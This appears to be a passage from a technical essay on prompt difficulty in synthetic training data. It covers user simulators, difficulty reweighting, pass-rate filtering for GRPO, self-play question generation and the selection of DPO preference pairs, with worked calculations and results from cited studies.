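Even the best simulators were far from the baseline, especially for writing. UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users, did best on writing, but its training data came from WildChat and overlapped with the test data. Choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation sometimes helped. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 this way gave 0.226 on coding, better than either alone but still about eight times the baseline.

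On coding, Gemini was good at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors. The researchers found that the gap arose because it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding messages, and because it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users mostly leave out.

Some of the gap may come from the assistant rather than the simulated user. The real users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulators talked to a 2026 Qwen model. People who get a good answer the first time have less reason to be curt. The comparison between real users doesn't correct for this, because both groups used the older assistants. Running the same simulators with GPT-3.5 would help test this.

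Evolved prompts may differ from real requests by more than these figures suggest, because Mehri and colleagues gave the simulators real goals, while a model that rewrites a prompt also changes its goal. But the simulators came fairly close to real users in how they made requests and gave context, and did worse on style and on the moves people make during a conversation. Some of those failures don't apply to evolved prompts, which have no later turns.

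In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a related problem from a month they spent at Stanford trying to train a simulator on model-written replies to Reddit posts. One post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. A carefully instructed model would agree or disagree, but for much the same reasons each time. Real people also mocked the post or wrote about why Reddit had become so political.

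They then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing budget. The reward, which measured how similar the trained model's reply was to the recorded one, rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely changed on the real ones. We should expect some of this difference because the synthetic replies lack variety, so a model can get close to all of them just by learning the typical one.

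Switching to a different generator may not help much. Wu and Khatua measured how predictable GPT-4o-mini's replies and real replies were to Qwen3-8B, which hadn't been trained on either set. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable as Qwen3-8B's own, while real replies were less predictable and much more varied. These were replies to posts rather than requests to an assistant, and an unpredictable message isn't necessarily a hard one. Still, the result suggests that a developer who compares evolved prompts only with other synthetic prompts will overestimate their variety.

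### Grounding synthetic prompts in real uses

Some generators try to start with a plausible user. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out what sort of person might have written each of a set of real instructions, and in what situation. They then reversed the process by having a model read a web document, describe a related situation, and write an instruction that someone in that situation might give. A document about boiler repair might lead to a tenant with no hot water, whose situation is a better reason for a constraint than an order to add one. This method produced a million instructions, called SynthQuestions. Models trained on them did well on several common benchmarks, but that doesn't show that the instructions have the same mix of topics or difficulty as real requests.

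Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magpie*, used no seeds. They gave a trained Llama model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a request. The idea is that a model trained on many conversations has learned something about what users ask. They collected 4 million requests this way, and one of their examples is "What materials should I use to build a nest?"

More than half of the requests in *Magpie*'s main collection were for information, which the paper describes as consistent with what people ask in practice. In OpenAI's recent data, about a fifth of requests were for information, though OpenAI counts practical advice separately and the two sets of categories don't match exactly. *Magpie* uses a small Llama model to label each request's difficulty, so it can't show whether its hard requests are as hard as users' hard requests.

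Wu and Khatua suggest using a small amount of real data as seeds for more targeted synthetic data. For prompt evolution, this would mean starting from WildChat instead of Alpaca. The first round would begin with real users' goals and wording, although ChatGPT's style would presumably replace more of the wording in each round.

### Matching the difficulty of real use

For a fair comparison of difficulty, a developer should first match the evolved prompts and user requests by topic. Suppose that in both sets, coding prompts have an average difficulty of 1 logit and all others an average of −1. If coding makes up 5% of user requests and 40% of evolved prompts, the overall averages are −0.9 and −0.2. The evolved set looks 0.7 logits harder, even though the two sets are equally difficult within each topic.

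The developer can then compare the spread of difficulty within each topic and give each prompt a weight:

weight = share of user requests ÷ share of training prompts

The shares below are invented, for a single topic.

| Difficulty | User requests | Evolved prompts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 15% | 3.33 |
| Medium | 35% | 35% | 1.00 |
| Hard | 15% | 50% | 0.30 |

In a set of 10,000 prompts, the 1,500 easy ones now count as 5,000 and the 5,000 hard ones count as 1,500. The price is precision, because a few prompts carry much of the weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

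effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 20,600, so the effective size is about 4,850, or 49% of the original. An average over the weighted set is roughly as noisy as one over 4,850 unweighted prompts. Discarding prompts until the mix matched would be worse, because the 1,500 easy prompts would have to make up half of the set, leaving only 3,000 in total. In this example, the simplest remedy is to add easy prompts, which could come from the seeds.

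The weights depend on correct difficulty labels. Suppose the developer labeled prompts by round, and 30% of those labeled hard were really easy. The weighted set would have 10.5% hard prompts instead of 15%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. Weighting also can't add a category that the evolved set lacks, such as vague requests.

The user shares are also uncertain. It is reasonable to take the shares of topics from OpenAI's current figures and the spread of difficulty within each topic from WildChat, but this assumes that WildChat's users ask for advice about as hard as what other people ask for. OpenAI also counts messages, so a long conversation counts many times, while a training set might include only its first prompt. The shares also go out of date, and a weight for writing based on July 2024 would now be about 60% too high.

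### Reasons not to match

Matching the difficulty of user requests is right for estimating how well a model will serve its users, but it may be wrong for training. If a model handles 98% of easy requests, 80% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, it fails 18.5% of all requests, given the user shares above. Hard requests make up 15% of use but 57% of the failures, while medium ones make up 38% of the failures and easy ones 5%. The evolved set's mix of 15% easy, 35% medium and 50% hard is much closer to the mix of failures than to that of requests. Reweighting it to match users would shift training toward requests that the model can already answer.

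Counting requests also treats them all as equally important. A wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together matters more than a dull birthday message, even if people ask for birthday messages far more often. Requests differ in size too, although size is not the same as importance. In Anthropic's figures on work conversations, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median.

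Some evidence suggests that prompts don't need to be realistic to produce good results. In the *Magpie* experiments, a Llama model trained on the self-generated requests did better on benchmarks than versions trained on ShareGPT or WildChat. But the answers also differed, so the users' requests may not have been the reason those versions did worse. Feuer and Hegde used their new answers to WildChat's prompts to build a training mix that beat Tulu 3's with 40% as many examples.

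Extra training on hard prompts is worthwhile only if they are hard for the same reasons as users' hard requests. If a model fails at users' requests mostly because they leave out much of the context, training it on complete requests with six constraints won't help much. A developer can check this by reading a few hundred real requests that the model fails, sorting them by cause of failure, and doing the same for the evolved prompts.

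## What wrong difficulty does to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the answer paired with a prompt, even if the prompt is the wrong difficulty. If difficulty is mislabeled, fine-tuning may therefore improve the model at a level where it needed no help. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, a prompt of the wrong difficulty may not change the model at all, so mislabeling may cause most of the computing time to be wasted on such prompts.

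### Fine-tuning on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the questions in one of their ten bins of estimated difficulty, tested it on the other nine, and compared the results with the model's accuracy before training. They repeated this for every bin in each of the six datasets and for seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, the largest Qwen model did well on the neighboring bins but much worse on the harder half. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. In BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. Results varied by dataset. In ARC, training on one bin rarely improved accuracy on another, while in GSM8K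 the Qwen models improved over a fairly wide range of difficulty and the Llama models mostly didn't.

The test questions may explain some of the fading. A model that already answers nearly all the easiest questions correctly can't improve much on them but can get much worse, whatever it trains on. Faulty questions tend to look hard, as Paquin and Jain found in MMLU, so a model trained on the hardest bin may be imitating more wrong answers. The bins were also small, since a tenth of the GSM8K questions is about 130 examples. But these problems don't explain why the largest gains were in the neighboring bins, and the pattern was similar across models.

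The results seem to contradict *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The paper also points out that hard data costs more to collect and contains more errors, so a developer who cares only about hard questions may still do better to collect easy ones.

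Kordi and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from how each group measured difficulty. Most earlier studies used human measures such as school grade, which are only weakly related to which questions models get wrong. Suppose a developer splits questions into easy and hard halves using a rating that correlates at 0.3 with estimated difficulty. If both are normally distributed, the halves differ on average by only about 0.5 standard deviations of estimated difficulty. If the developer instead sorts the questions into ten bins by estimated difficulty, the easiest and hardest bins differ by about 3.5 standard deviations. A model could easily generalize between the two halves but fail to generalize between those two bins.

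That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the seven measures that Hase and colleagues used came from a model's own errors, and they found the same result with it. The two groups also made different comparisons. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard questions right before training, 42% after training on easy questions and 43% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would compare the 42% with the 43% and correctly conclude that easy data is almost as good as hard data, while Kordi and colleagues would compare it with the 40% and correctly conclude that easy data barely helps.

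Another disputed finding comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which trains an evaluator on easy tasks and then uses it to score a model's answers to harder ones. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several answers or as a reward in reinforcement learning. An evaluator may well transfer to hard tasks better than a model that has to write the answers, so this result could hold even if Kordi and colleagues are right about fine-tuning.

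Kordi and colleagues trained on existing benchmark questions, and on one difficulty bin at a time, which few developers would do. If their finding carries over to evolved prompts, a model learns most at the prompts' actual difficulty, whatever their labels say. Wrong labels would sometimes be harmless or even helpful. For example, a set of fourth-round prompts that was meant to be hard but is really a mixture covers more levels than the developer planned. Filtering by label is riskier. A developer who keeps only prompts rated hard could end up training on almost no hard prompts if many of them were mislabeled and discarded.

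### Groups that teach nothing

Most of the reinforcement learning studies in this area use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers each prompt several times, and training compares the answers within that group. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward:

advantage of answer i = rᵢ − average of r₁, …, rₙ

Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the six wrong ones have −0.25. Training makes the first kind more probable and the second kind less. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would give about 1.73 and −0.58.) If all eight answers pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. With a pass rate of p, the chance of such a wasted group is

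p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The table gives this chance for four starting pass rates. The last two columns show what the Rasch model predicts if training raises the language model's ability by one or two logits and the prompts stay the same.

| Starting pass rate | Wasted at the start | After 1 logit | After 2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 34% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | 8% | 36% |
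| 0.90 | 43% | 73% | 89% |

If a developer wants prompts with a pass rate of 0.5 but gets prompts with a pass rate of 0.9, 43% of the groups are wasted when the model writes eight answers per prompt. Using 16 answers per prompt cuts the waste to 19%, but the model then writes about 20 answers for every useful group, up from 14.

A set's average pass rate can look ideal even when its prompts are too easy or too hard. If a model always passes half of the prompts and never passes the other half, the average is 0.5, but every group is wasted because all its attempts earn the same reward. The problems that Liang and colleagues had a model write at "competition level" were partly split this way.

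### Why the hardest problems can work best

The table also suggests that it is better to start with prompts somewhat too hard for the model, because they become the right difficulty as it improves. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested this with GSM8K's training problems. They had each model attempt every problem five times, then trained separate copies of it on the tenth of the problems with the highest pass rates, the tenth with the lowest, a tenth from the middle and a random tenth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on the test problems.

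| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Wasted groups explain much of this. When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest problems, only about 4% of groups had both passes and failures, compared with 34% for the hardest. Llama started out much weaker at GSM8K, so even on its easiest problems 21% of groups had both, and it hardly mattered which tenth of the problems it trained on.

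The hardest tenth here came from a set of school problems, many of which the models could already solve. The hardest tenth of a set of olympiad problems might have a pass rate near zero and waste nearly every group. Training on a random tenth came within five points of training on the hardest tenth for every model, so a developer without difficulty labels would have lost fairly little. Choosing the easiest tenth by mistake, because the labels were reversed, would have lost about 30 points with either Qwen model.

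Some of the "hard" problems may not have been hard. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it must have started at 61% or lower, which is a poor score for that model on school mathematics. It may often have reached the right number but written it in a form that the checker didn't accept. Those problems would have low pass rates, and training on them would teach the model the expected format. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the hardest tenth improved Qwen3-4B's results on a much harder competition, but the gain was one problem, from five of 15 to six.

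Kordi and colleagues suggest that this study overestimated how well hard data transfers to easy questions. But the two experiments are hard to compare. Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning and tested on the whole GSM8K test set together, so their result doesn't show how the gains were divided between easy and hard problems.

### Filtering by pass rate

The simplest remedy is to have the model attempt every prompt before training and drop those it always passes or always fails. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 78,000 public mathematics problems and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model attempted each problem eight times. It passed 81.5% of the problems every time, failed 6.3% every time, and had mixed results on only 12.2%.

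Training on the whole collection raised the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 62.3%, while training on a filtered subset raised it to 67.0%. That filter also required at least one correct answer that ended within the length limit. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 can look too easy after eight attempts, but the mistake does little harm, because such a prompt would have wasted 43% of its groups anyway.

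The more serious limitation is that a filter can only choose from the prompts a developer already has. It throws out the problems the model never solves, which are the best guide to what the model still has to learn. An obvious workaround is to show those problems and their solutions to a stronger model, ask it for variations, and filter them by pass rate, which is close to prompt evolution with a good filter at the end.

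Lu and colleagues found that training on filtered variations of the seed prompts didn't help. In a controlled run, it gave an average of 63.9% on four competition benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for training on the original seeds. The variations had suitable pass rates, but most were shallow rewrites. GPT-5.6 scored 300 of them on whether they kept the seed's reasoning and whether they were really new, and only 3% did well on both. Fewer than half of the seeds the model had never solved produced a usable variation.

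Their own method takes the hard problem apart first:

1. A strong model solves the problem and splits it into up to three easier ones, which it may split again.
2. Weaker models try the original problem with the solved easier ones in front of them. If this doesn't help any of them, the strong model has to find another split.
3. The strong model writes new, harder versions of the smallest problems and combines them step by step into a new full-sized problem.
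4. The program keeps the result if the model in training solves it on some attempts and fails on others, with at least one correct answer inside the length limit.

In the controlled run, these problems gave 69.2%. Three quarters of the never-solved seeds produced at least one usable problem, and nearly 20% of the problems did well on both of GPT-5.6's scores. In the main experiment, the average on eight benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 69.8%.

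Part of that gain probably came from practice at finishing within the length limit, which was 16,000 tokens in training. When the models could write 32,000 tokens, the advantage over the untrained model shrank from 8.3 points to 1.5, and the model trained on the filtered collection scored 3.9 points below the untrained one. But on 47 much harder competition problems, Lu and colleagues' method was still 10.9 points ahead at the longer limit, so the model seems to have learned some mathematics.

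### Rewriting what the model already passes

Developers can also use pass rates to decide which prompts to rewrite. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) started from 8,072 mathematics questions about images. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempted each question 16 times. If it passed at least 12 times, the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a much harder version with the same answer, without including the answer in the prompt.

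The Qwen model then attempted each rewrite 16 times. A rewrite went into the training set if the model reached the old answer in at least four attempts, which suggests that the question is sound, and in at least two fewer attempts than on the seed. This produced 3,380 evolved prompts. Evol-Instruct has no comparable step.

The average number of passes fell from 15.1 for the selected seeds to 6.3 for the rewrites. The rules guaranteed some fall, but this one is large. In training with groups of eight, a prompt with the seeds' average would waste about 63% of its groups, and a prompt with the rewrites' average would waste about 2%.

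The benefit to the trained model was small. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 58.0% with the rewrites and 57.0% without them. Comparisons using about half of the seeds are more informative:

| Training set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 56.5% |
| Seeds and checked rewrites | 57.2% |
| Seeds and unchecked rewrites | 55.8% |
| Seeds and rewrites checked on Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.7% |
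| Rewrites in place of their seeds | 56.1% |

These differences are small enough that another training run might change their order. Still, checking difficulty on the wrong model was no better than not checking it. If Gemini were two logits stronger than the Qwen model, a rewrite that Gemini passes a quarter of the time would have a pass rate of about 4% for the Qwen model, which would waste 70% of its groups. The last row fits Kordi and colleagues' advice to keep a range of difficulties, since replacing the easy seeds with harder rewrites did worse than keeping both.

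### Adjusting difficulty during training

A problem set that matches the model's ability at the start of training becomes too easy as the model improves. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating problems during training and continually adjusting their difficulty. It turns programming-contest problems into 2,739 "environments", each of which can produce endless problems of one type at a chosen difficulty level. The level usually controls the size of some part of the problem, such as the length of a list or the number of connections in a network.

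After each training step, the program updates the level, d, from the model's latest accuracy:

new d = old d + β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

With β at 2 and a target of 0.5, the level rises by half a step when the model gets 75% right. Since problems come only in whole levels, the program mixes problems from adjacent levels. A level of 2.3 means three problems at level 3 for every seven at level 2.

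Training uses 64 environments at a time. The program replaces an environment when its level has stopped rising over the last ten steps, when the model has failed everything in it for five steps, or when it has spent five steps at the top level. A retired environment can return later, when the model may be ready for it.

After training with SCALER, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 52.0% after training on the fixed MATH dataset and 53.5% with RLVE, an earlier system that also adapts difficulty but uses hand-built environments. The model did worse when the researchers chose difficulty levels at random, which is fairly direct evidence that controlling difficulty helps. But training with SCALER took about 960 GPU-hours, compared with fewer than 500 for the fixed datasets, mostly because harder problems led the model to write longer answers. The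 comparison would be fairer with equal computing time, although progress on the fixed datasets had already slowed.

This works because a longer list reliably makes these problems harder. A request to plan a dinner party has no similar setting that controls its difficulty, and the number of rewriting rounds is a poor substitute.

### Rewarding the generator for difficulty

Another approach is to train the model that writes the prompts. Huang and colleagues do this in *R-Zero* (2025), where one copy of a model writes questions for another, much as in VisPlay. According to *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the question writer's reward is highest when about half of the other copy's answers agree. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised a small Qwen model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 points in general reasoning, without any outside questions.

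R-Zero also uses the most common answer as the key, with similar results. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the share of correct keys fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% by the third.

The key is least reliable when two answers are about equally common. If five of ten answers are 12 and the other five are all different, 12 is probably right, but if the other five are all 15, 12 is no better supported than 15. Wei and colleagues therefore drop questions when the second most common answer is too close to the first. Their system averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. The gain can't all be attributed to the filter, because their system also uses a separate model to work out why answers failed and to request questions about those mistakes.

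A key that doesn't depend on agreement makes it possible to reward difficulty more safely. Pedrozo, Dollis and colleagues (2026), in *SQL-Zero*, train models to turn questions into database queries. The question writer produces a query first and then a question to go with it. Running the query gives the correct result. Its reward for difficulty depends on k, the number of correct answers in n attempts by the other copy:

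reward = (n − k)/(n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and otherwise 0

*π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for questions that require web searches. The formula comes from *Dr. Zero* (2026), in which the reward for easy questions shrinks as the solver improves, creating an incentive to write harder ones.

With five attempts, the reward is highest when exactly one is correct, which looks like a target pass rate of 20%. But a question with that pass rate has a 33% chance of no correct answers and so no reward. If the pass rate is p, the average reward is

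(5/4) × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵]

and this is highest when p is about 0.33. A question writer that follows the reward should therefore aim for questions that the solver gets right about a third of the time. Only about 4% of groups of eight would be wasted at that level, and the questions would stay useful for a while as the solver improved.

SQL-Zero raised accuracy on BIRD, a database benchmark, from 38.7% to 45.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 51.1% to 58.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Pedrozo and colleagues also tried the larger model with an untrained question writer. Within 75 steps, accuracy fell below its starting level, while in more and more groups all eight answers were correct. They stopped the run.

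Wasted groups alone can't explain the fall, because a group with equal rewards doesn't push the model in any direction. The damage must have come from the other groups, and faulty prompts may have been overrepresented among them. For example, suppose 95% of prompts are sound, with a pass rate of 0.98, and 5% are faulty, with a pass rate of 0.5. Only 15% of the groups from sound prompts have mixed results, but almost all the groups from faulty prompts do, so faulty prompts supply about 26% of the groups the model learns from. If the sound prompts also had a pass rate of 0.5, faulty prompts would supply only 5%. Prompts that are too easy could therefore make a small number of faults much more harmful.

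This is only a possible explanation, because the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The successful version also penalized repetitive questions, unlike the failed one, and each was run only once.

Even the trained question writer didn't control difficulty very well. Over three iterations with the larger model, 30%, 20% and 27% of its questions got between one and four correct answers out of five. Most of the gain came in the first iteration, and later iterations lowered the larger model's accuracy on an unfamiliar set of databases below its starting level.

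In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward in Absolute Zero, a similar system for programming problems, so that it was highest at a pass rate of 0.5. Validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from something other than targeting a middling pass rate. One changed reward in one system doesn't establish that, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect much from hitting a pass rate if the questions are repetitive or teach the wrong things.

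### When to use a panel instead

A pass rate applies only to one model at one time, under one set of conditions. Lu and colleagues took the problems that a small model, GPT-5-nano, didn't always solve, and sorted them into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Switching to a different model moved 32.3% of them to another category. Raising gpt-oss-120b's length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%.

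Training can still help when the difficulty of the problems is poorly matched to the model. Lu and colleagues trained a second model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, on the problems they had selected for gpt-oss-120b, and its average rose from 72.4% to 77.9%. But a developer who plans a long training run, or wants to train several models on the same prompts, has to measure pass rates repeatedly.

Difficulty estimates from a panel can save some of this work, because they stay the same while the model's ability changes. Measuring pass rates for 100,000 prompts with eight attempts each takes 800,000 answers every time. If a panel has already calibrated the prompts, the developer can instead have the current model answer 500 of them once to estimate its ability to within about 0.1 logits. The Rasch model then predicts pass rates between 20% and 80% for all prompts within 1.4 logits of that ability.

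The predictions will be rough, since models have particular strengths. If this model's aptitude for a prompt typically differs from its general ability by 0.8 logits, a prompt with a predicted pass rate of 0.5 could easily have an actual rate of 0.31 or 0.69. The predictions are still good enough for GRPO, because even at 0.69 only about 5% of groups are wasted.

But calibrating the collection with a panel of forty models would take four million answers, enough for five full measurements of pass rates. For a single model and a short run, measuring that model's pass rates directly makes more sense. A panel becomes worthwhile when many models or many stages of training will use the same prompts.

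## Difficulty and the coverage of alignment training

The coverage of an alignment training set is the share of expected use for which it has enough informative prompts. Measuring it requires checking each combination of behavior, kind of request and difficulty, because a model that is honest about easy questions may bluff on hard ones, and one that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out with a tool. The grid below has three behaviors, two kinds of request and two levels of difficulty, with an invented example in each cell.

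| Behavior | Chat, easy | Chat, hard | Tools, easy | Tools, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Say that the photo is missing | Point out a subtle gap in the user's proof | Report that a file won't open | Report that a long data transfer lost a few records |
| Refusing harm | Decline to write a threat | Notice that a chemistry question is really about a weapon | Decline to delete a rival's files | Notice that a routine script would copy customers' passwords |
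| Following intent | Keep a summary to one page | Reconcile six wishes for a wedding speech | Rename files as asked | Fix a bug without weakening the tests |

Wrong difficulty labels can make a nearly empty cell look full. Suppose a developer wants at least 200 prompts in every cell and has 3,000 easy prompts and 20 hard ones about honesty with tools. A judge model that labels 90% of each group correctly will label 300 of the easy prompts and 18 of the hard ones as hard, so the hard cell seems to hold 318 prompts. If hard requests about honesty with tools make up 10% of expected use and every other cell is full, the developer will believe that coverage is 100% when it is 90%.

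Even with a judge that is right 90% of the time, the error is this large, but only because the neighboring cell has so many prompts. Prompt evolution can easily create the same situation, since many rewrites meant to be hard stay easy. Reweighting the set to match real use wouldn't help, because most of the extra weight would go to the 300 easy prompts. If a judge instead calls hard prompts easy, a full cell looks empty, which wastes money on unnecessary prompts but doesn't hide a gap.

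An empty cell matters less if training in the other cells carries over to it. Kordi and colleagues found that accuracy gains shrank as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew, but they trained on exam-style questions with right answers. Training to refuse harmful requests may carry over better or worse.

### Dropping the hardest preference pairs

Much of alignment training uses pairs of answers, so a cell also needs informative pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model:

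gap = β × [log(P(chosen)/P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected)/P_ref(rejected))]

loss = −log(1/(1 + exp(−gap)))

P is the model's probability for an answer, P_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant that the developer sets. The gap, called the implicit reward gap, starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training makes the chosen answer e^5 times more probable and the rejected one e^15 times less probable, the gap is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. At a gap of −2, where the model has moved toward the rejected answer, the loss is 2.13. Training to lower the loss gives the most weight to the pairs with the most negative gaps.

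Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this loss to measure difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a set of pairs in half, trained a model on each half, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged each pair's losses. A pair is difficult by this measure if training on other pairs doesn't teach the model to prefer the pair's chosen answer. The measure seems to capture something stable, because models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the same 300 test pairs in much the same order, even when the training data changed.

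Gao and colleagues then trained four models on two public datasets. All four did better when trained on the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs than on the whole set. Ordering the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from dropping the hard ones. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, dropping the hardest half of the larger dataset raised win rates by 9 to 16 percentage points. A Mistral model went from 12.5% to 28.9% and a Llama model from 15.5% to 25.3%. After a correction for answer length, these two gains were 12 and 7 points, so longer answers account for some of the improvement.

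Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. For Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the best share of the smaller dataset to train on was 64%, 71% and 81%, respectively. If that trend continues, few of these pairs may be too hard for today's largest models, and a developer who reused the 50% cutoff would discard useful data.

An alternative explanation is that the hardest pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen, but mislabeling probably isn't the main cause. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help. But swapping every pair helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If a third were wrong before, two thirds would be wrong afterward. A better test used a reward model to find and correct individual mistakes, and this raised the same two win rates by less than a point. Mislabeling does occur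 at the extreme. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer is the punctuated phrase, and the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast.

Dropping hard pairs also reduced coverage somewhat. Mathematics prompts tend to be difficult, and after training on the easiest half of the pairs, the Mistral model scored 14.5% on GSM8K, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format, but the other three models also scored 1 to 6 points lower than with ordinary DPO. The win rates did not reveal these drops. If pairs about subtle harm are also mostly difficult, the same filter could remove them without the win rates showing it, though nobody seems to have checked.

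### A method that keeps them

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, arguing that these are the hardest and the most useful for training. They calculated the gaps with a Llama model that had already been preference-trained, then trained other models on the selected pairs.

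On four datasets, models trained on the selected tenth had length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates about one point higher than models trained on a random tenth. Compared with the selected tenth, training on all the pairs was about as good on two of the datasets and 1.1 and 2.4 points worse on the others. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models, and those results bear more directly on alignment. Reward models trained on the selected tenth were 1.4 to 4.3 points more accurate on safety comparisons than those trained on all the pairs. But on one dataset, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth gave 63.4%, so most of that loss came from using so few pairs.

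For any one model, the two methods rank pairs by difficulty in the same order, because the loss rises as the gap falls, and sorting by smallest gap is therefore equivalent to sorting by highest loss. Qi and colleagues treat a negative gap as smaller than zero, so the pairs they keep first are the ones Gao and colleagues would drop first.

The argument for keeping small gaps doesn't quite fit this ranking, because it assumes that gaps in well-labeled data are zero or above, so that a small gap means the model rates the two answers about equally. The top-ranked pairs are instead those where the model strongly favors the rejected answer. If the Llama model rated the rejected answer higher in more than a tenth of the pairs, every selected pair was of this kind.

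Huang, Wu and colleagues separate indecision from disagreement in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025). They take the absolute difference between a separate reward model's scores for the two answers and subtract the absolute value of the implicit gap. They call the result alignment potential. In the invented example below, the reward model's scores differ by 6 for every pair, and all the implicit gaps come from one model.

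| Implicit gap | DPO loss | Gao and colleagues keep it | Qi and colleagues keep it | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | First | Last | 1 |
| 0 | 0.69 | Second | Second | 6 |
| −5 | 5.01 | Last | First | 1 |

Only alignment potential favors pairs whose two answers the model scores about equally. In a real example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. Ranking by smallest gap would put this faulty pair near the top, but its alignment potential is 0.7, about half the dataset average. Models trained on the 40% of pairs with the most alignment potential outperformed models trained on 40% chosen by either gap alone.

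The choice of difficulty measure seems to matter more than the size of the model used to compute the gaps. *Less is More* (2025) reports that implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with the gaps in a reward model's scores. Its method gives low priority to any pair with a small gap on either measure, which is closer to dropping hard pairs than to keeping them.

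The conflict over hard pairs could come partly from which models the researchers used to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues used copies of the model they planned to train, and found that a smaller model's ranking worked less well. Qi and colleagues used a separate model that was already aligned, so a pair they ranked as hard may not have been hard for the model they trained. They compared their method with one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't the method in Gao and colleagues' paper. The comparison also kept only 10% of the pairs, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts as well. Training one model on both ends of a single ranking would be a fairer test.

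### What harder prompts do to the answers

None of these measures gives the difficulty of the prompt itself. In Gao and colleagues' data, one of the easiest pairs comes from a request to put the missing spaces into a sentence, and one of the hardest comes from the request to punctuate the phrase about the ferry. The two prompts are about equally simple, but the first pair is easy because its rejected answer is full of giggling and bouncing and never does the task. A pair can also be hard because both answers are good, as with two pleasant birthday messages. A developer who evolves a prompt to make it harder therefore can't assume that the resulting pair will be either harder or easier to learn from.

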